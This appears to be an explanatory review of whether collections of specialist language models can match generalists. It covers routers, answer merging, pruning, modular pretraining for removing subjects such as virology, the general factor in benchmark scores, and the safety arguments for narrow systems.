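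Some pairs of leading routers picked different models for as many as 70% of the questions, but the typical difference in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each router's extra successes roughly cancelled out the other's. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and have trouble predicting which will succeed on a particular question. Thirteen times as much training data, together with fine-tuning and a larger network for processing the questions, raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

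The difficulty is clearest on questions that few models can answer. In a second test, Li, Zhang and colleagues used 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. For 12% of the questions, three or fewer models were right. Two leading routers picked a correct model for 23% to 25% of these questions, while a random choice would succeed at most 15% of the time.

Part of the gap to the ideal router comes from luck, though. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the best of the 20 small models scored 59% and the ideal router 97%. If 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, so the ideal router would score 99.7%.

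Lu and colleagues tested for one form of luck by giving nine models ten attempts at each question and using the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained. Using the majority result removes luck that varies between attempts, but not the luck of a model that consistently reaches the right option by bad reasoning. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for bias in the ideal score and estimates that an ideal router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. Much of the potential gain from routing therefore seems real, though current routers achieve little of it.

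In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice, and Lee counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, and at least one other model was right on 29 of the 49 it missed. Choosing one model for each type of task could recover up to 21 of those 29. Using a fixed table to choose a model by task type and language gave correct answers to 262 questions and cost $3.33, while the best single model cost $7.69.

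Lee built and tested the table on the same questions, with only 14 for each combination of task and language, so the table's lead is partly luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) addresses the same statistical problem of how much of a router's gain one can be sure of after trying many models and routers. Also, when Lee repeated the whole test with identical settings, 5.4% of the individual results changed. But the finding agrees with *LLMRouterBench*, in which the best router did slightly worse than choosing one model for each benchmark. Most of routers' current gain appears to come from recognising the type of task, which often takes no machine learning.

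### Merging several answers

Merging models' answers avoids having to predict which model will be right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The score is the share of instructions for which an AI judge prefers the system's answer to one by GPT-4, corrected for length.

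In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models in a mixture need to be different. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with six answers from the best of those models, and the same model merged the answers in both cases.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Best of the six models, one answer | 53.1 |
| Six different models, merged | 59.1 |
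| Best model, six answers merged | 65.7 |

Mixing different models scored 6 points higher than a single answer from the best model, but using repeated answers from that model scored more than 12 points higher.

Li, Lin and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between quality and diversity. Merging works better when the answers are good and when they differ, but adding more models for diversity usually brings in weaker ones. The other five models here scored between 25.4 and 43.9 on their own. In more than 200 experiments, the result depended more on quality than on diversity, and the best mixtures tended to have high quality and fairly low diversity.

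A majority vote among three models shows the same trade-off. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them are right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone.

Li, Lin and colleagues also tested models with strengths in general knowledge, mathematics or reasoning about code. Repeated answers from the best model for each test beat all 13 mixtures they tried. But this method used a different model for each test, which the researchers picked by hand, as a perfect task router would do automatically. The result is therefore evidence against merging answers from different specialists, but for sending each task to the right one. When they combined the three tests into one task, two of the mixtures did better, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

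### Routers in commercial products

The best-known commercial router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for paying customers and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Fortune (2025) quotes Anand Chowdhary, a software entrepreneur: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI also let users choose between automatic, fast and "thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

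In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for users on the free and cheapest paid plans and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI said the change was meant to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred quick answers. The episode is therefore weak evidence about routing accuracy, since a router can pick the model with the best answer and still annoy people who don't want to wait.

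Newer products choose a model for each step of an agent's work. Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model* describes NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, which can use a strong model to plan a software repair, a smaller one to write the changes, and the strong model again if the tests fail. The test results give the router information that the question alone does not contain, and Lu and colleagues argue that better routing may require such information. NVIDIA reports that in its own tests, Switchyard cost about a third as much as using Claude Opus 4.8 alone, with similar accuracy.

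OrcaRouter, a company that sells access to more than 200 models, lets customers send difficult prompts to stronger models or merge several models' answers. In a press release, OrcaRouter (2026) claims, citing internal tests, that such combinations can perform about as well as Claude Fable 5 at a lower cost.

These products mostly use generalist models that differ in strengths, speed and price, so their success would not show that narrowly trained models can replace a generalist.

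### When a collection wins

A collection needs specialists that beat generalists in their own domains. Anyone building a router has to measure this, because a model's name can be misleading. Among the 20 small models in *LLMRouterBench*, the medical model UltraMedical scored 68.5% on medical exam questions, while the generalist Qwen3-8B scored 79.2%. The financial model Fin-R1 scored 68.7% on financial questions, below Qwen3-8B's 74.5%, but Fin-R1 tied for first place on HumanEval, a programming test.

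The models also have to make different mistakes. If two models are each right 80% of the time, an ideal router scores 80% when they fail on the same questions and 96% when their errors are independent. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the ideal router gained less and less as more models were added to a pool, and that a few well-chosen models could beat a larger random selection.

Routing has to be reliable and use little computation, which is easiest when tasks come in different formats. Ordinary software can tell apart a chess position, a protein sequence and a grid of air pressures, and send each to the right model with almost no computation. Few requests involve more than one of them, and the specialists in all three fields are far ahead of general-purpose language models. Legal and medical questions are harder to route because both arrive as ordinary text and some need both kinds of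 knowledge. A generalist may also already do nearly as well on them as the specialists.

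## Where a mixture of specialists ends and a generalist begins

In August 2025, ChatGPT looked like one assistant to its users, but a router behind it was choosing between two models. Whether that counts as one model depends on whether "one model" means the parameters a developer stores together, those that training adjusts together, those that run on one input, or the product people use.

All four meanings refer to the same thing for a dense model, but not for other systems. An MoE model is stored and trained as one network, but only some of its experts run on each token. Specialists fine-tuned from one base were a single model throughout pretraining but are used as separate models. No single line therefore divides mixtures of specialists from generalists, but five narrower questions have clearer answers.

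### Five tests

- Shared parameters: do inputs on different subjects pass through some of the same parameters?
- Joint training: did training on one subject adjust parameters that now handle the others?
- Unit routed: does the system choose its parts for each token, each document or each request?
- Independent parts: does a part still work when someone removes the rest?
- Ability of the whole: can the system do tasks that none of its parts can do alone?

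| System | Shared parameters | Joint training | Unit routed | Does a part work alone? | Can the whole do what no part can? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | All | Yes | None | Partly, after pruning | Yes |
| Standard MoE | All except routed experts | Yes | Token | Usually poorly | Yes |
| EMO | All except routed experts | Yes | Document, then token | Yes, within a subject | Probably |
| Fine-tuned copies of one base | None in use | In pretraining only | Request | Yes | Only with a coordinator |
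| Unrelated models behind a router | None | No | Request | Yes | Only with a coordinator |

Where the generalist begins depends on the test. If the test is whether the parts share parameters, the line falls between EMO and the fine-tuned copies. If it is joint training, the copies also count as generalist, because most of their knowledge comes from one broad pretraining run. If it is whether a part works alone, the line falls between a standard MoE and EMO, which differ only in their training.

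Whether a system's parts were trained together matters most for the claim that generality helps, because transfer between tasks happens during training. The success of specialists fine-tuned from copies of one broadly trained model is therefore evidence for broad training, even though the copies share nothing when they run.

Whether the whole system can do more than any one of its parts also matters, but only if the parts can work alone. A single expert from a standard MoE can't generate text by itself, so the whole model trivially does more. The comparison is informative for separate legal and medical models, and in the negligence example, picking either one fails.

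The other tests mostly concern engineering. Sharing parameters saves storage but allows interference, and routing between smaller units lets more parts contribute to one answer. Whether a part works alone is little evidence of whether breadth helped, because the part may owe its ability to training alongside the rest. Wang and colleagues found that, on subject tests, small groups of EMO's experts match or beat models trained from scratch that use the same amount of memory. But those smaller models had to cover every subject, so the result favours specialising at the end and does not compare it with narrow training.

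### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

How well a part works alone depends on how a network stores its skills. Michaud and colleagues, whose parity networks needed simple tasks to learn a hard one, also tried to turn broad networks into narrow ones by pruning. They gave each neuron a score for its importance to the task they wanted to keep:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|$$

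Here $L$ is the loss on that task, $\theta$ is the full set of parameters, and $\theta_{-g}$ is the same set without neuron $g$. They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores.

Michaud and colleagues first pruned small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. Some neurons mattered to both families, so pruning did not separate them cleanly. After the researchers had pruned as much as they could while keeping one composite task, a little retraining often restored part of the other. The overlap varied with the networks' random starting values, and in some networks the unwanted task was permanently lost.

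Further training could separate the tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained the network on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty added to the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each term measures the overall size of one neuron's weights, so the penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero. The network then needed fewer of its neurons, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

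The same team then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. In one run they removed half the neurons in its feed-forward networks and a fifth of the dimensions of its token vectors, choosing which to remove by relevance, then retrained the model on Python. After about 5,400 steps its loss had returned to its original value of about 1.30. A model with the same number of components removed at random reached 1.301 at the same step. Choosing by relevance had helped at first, but the advantage disappeared during retraining.

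Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons", at least none detectable with their scores, which they estimated from gradients because measuring every component's score directly would have taken too long. For neurons, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured scores (both on a log scale), but for vector dimensions only 0.05. The relevance-based choice of dimensions was therefore itself close to random. Retraining can also hide differences that matter at first. When Jha deleted experts without retraining, random choices did far worse than the best selection rule.

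Pruning still produced better small Python models, reaching a lower loss for a given size and amount of Python data than training from scratch or distilling from a larger Llama. When the task was to classify only even handwritten digits, pruning also gave smaller networks for the same accuracy. The distilled students started from random parameters, which put them at a disadvantage. The comparisons also leave out the compute used to pretrain the original model, so the advice to prune is for someone who already has a generalist.

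The paper acknowledges that its pruning method was simple and that the team did not adjust the language-model training settings for each model size. The team also tested the pruned language models only on Python, which is a more serious limit because the models, though smaller, may not have been narrow.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, seem at first to contradict the finding that skills are spread out. They deleted only neurons that mattered little to the chosen language, subject and type of task. With a quarter of the model removed this way and no retraining, Llama3-8B kept 92% of its performance on summarising Korean legal texts, 83% on English medical questions and 94% on judging the tone of Chinese shopping reviews.

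But the wider tests suggest that most of the deleted neurons contributed little to any task. On average, the pruned versions of Llama3-8B kept 83% to 92% of the original's scores in their specialities and 80% on general English tests. If the method had extracted a self-contained specialist, the general scores should have fallen much further.

### Training a model so that parts come off

Developers can also plan for removal before training starts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each feed-forward layer of a dense model, one for each subject that a developer may later want to remove. The layer's output is

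$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core network, which always runs, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. No router learns to make this choice. During training, the label on each batch of text decides it. Text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so much of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method in which text on the unwanted subject never updates the parameters that the developer plans to keep.

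Roland and colleagues tested their method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters, with subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With the module for a subject switched off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject's text, so one training run could replace five separate ones. Restoring a removed subject by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens was roughly as hard as teaching it to a model trained without it. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could recover part of the subject in either kind of model.

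An experiment with children's stories shows how much of a model's ability on a subject belongs to no module. An ordinary model trained without any stories about deadlines predicted those stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did when it was 65% of the way through training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. Stories about deadlines use the same English as other stories, so a model learns that English even if it never sees a deadline, and removing one subject doesn't remove the abilities it shares with others.

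GRAM removes a chosen subject from a generalist, which is easier than keeping only one subject. A virology module is useless without the core, so a strong virology specialist built this way would consist of the core plus that module and would keep nearly all of the general model.

### Would a complete set of narrow models lose anything?

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether generality is one ability or a collection of many. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay on an online forum, proposes a "subtraction test", which is to imagine that separate narrow models have every capability people hope to get from artificial general intelligence, and then check whether anything of value is missing. The essay finds that most arguments for generality are really arguments for particular capabilities, such as adaptability or transfer learning.

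Whether a collection of specialists covering "every capability" is missing anything depends on which capabilities are listed. If the list includes learning unfamiliar tasks and combining knowledge from several fields, nothing is missing, but only because those abilities are already general, and a model that can adapt to any task isn't narrow. If the list contains only tasks that somebody has named, the collection doesn't cover tasks nobody thought of or tasks that need several specialists at once.

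The essay similarly distinguishes breadth from generality. System A has 1,000 capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has 100, but can extend each to slightly unfamiliar tasks. According to the essay, System B is more valuable if it can keep using each new task to reach the next. If every capability led to three new ones without overlap, System B would have 400 after one step and 1,300 after two. If it could take only one step, System A would still have more capabilities.

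The essay also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that no model can be best at every possible problem. This is a weak objection to generalists because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have much in common.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

If one ability underlies everything a model does, models that score higher on one test should tend to score higher on others, and they largely do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

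Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the source of this agreement with principal component analysis, which combines many scores into one:

$$G_m = \sum_j w_j z_{mj}$$

Here $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, and the method chooses the weights $w_j$ so that $G$ captures as much of the variation between models as possible. $G$, the first component, captured about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component was called "Claudiness".

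Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. A developer with a larger budget can spend more on both mathematics and law, and its model will do better at both even if progress in one doesn't help the other.

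The analysis acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The method fills in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Other analyses find a larger general component but have the same difficulty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates such figures. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the share fell to 77%. This adjustment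 does not remove the effect of differences in budget between developers who release models in the same month.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among the newest. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the change can't be confirmed statistically.

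After subtracting the general component from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and interprets this as hidden specialisation. But much of the negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, the remainders must almost cancel out, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and the actual average was −0.24. Which benchmarks were still positively correlated is more informative than how many correlations were negative. Hard mathematics was still positively correlated with hard science questions, and simple arithmetic with programming.

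The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and another that found a single factor. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for profiling AI abilities, points out that a capability all the models share explains none of the differences between them. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, reading won't appear as a factor, although nearly every test requires it. Researchers can therefore find a single factor even when the models have many abilities.

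The team instead defines 18 capabilities in advance and rates how much of each a task requires. It can use these ratings to predict fairly well whether a model will succeed on a new kind of task. But capabilities that are useful for describing models may still improve together in training.

To find out, researchers have to change a model and observe the effects. They could take copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. Each copy would improve about equally at everything if the deep view is right, but only at its own skill if the contingent view is right. The experiments that trained models only on mathematics are a partial version of this test. Their gains mostly transferred poorly to other skills, which favours the contingent view for late training, though pretraining may work differently.

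An intermediate possibility, that skills are distinct but share many of the same parts, as in the parity tasks, may fit more of the evidence. Scores on different skills would then be correlated, and pruning the model would reveal few components that serve only one skill. Further training in one skill might still do little for the others, because the model would already have learned the parts they share.

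### What this means for safety

Some researchers want strong narrow systems because they expect them to be safer. Michaud and colleagues list several reasons. A narrow system may lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Its workings may be easier to understand and its properties easier to verify. Acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a set of narrow tools may leave people with more control than a single general agent.

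Whether a narrow system can be strong depends on where a generalist's ability comes from, which is disputed. If the ability consists of many task-specific mechanisms, developers should in principle be able to copy only the relevant ones into a small model. If it comes from one general algorithm, a narrow system without that algorithm may be weak, and one with it may be narrow only in what it currently knows, since it might learn a missing subject from a textbook in its prompt.

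In the intermediate case, strong narrow systems would be possible but harder to obtain safely. Developers might first have to train a broad model to learn the shared parts, then narrow it. Someone would have to keep that dangerous generalist secure.

A narrow model isn't necessarily safe either. A model limited to virology could still help someone make a weapon, so Roland and colleagues propose giving only trusted users access to the virology module. Systems that are safe separately may also become dangerous when someone connects them. Drexler regarded a complete set of AI services as a form of general intelligence, and if a coordinator can combine services to do things that none can do alone, testing each service separately will miss those abilities.
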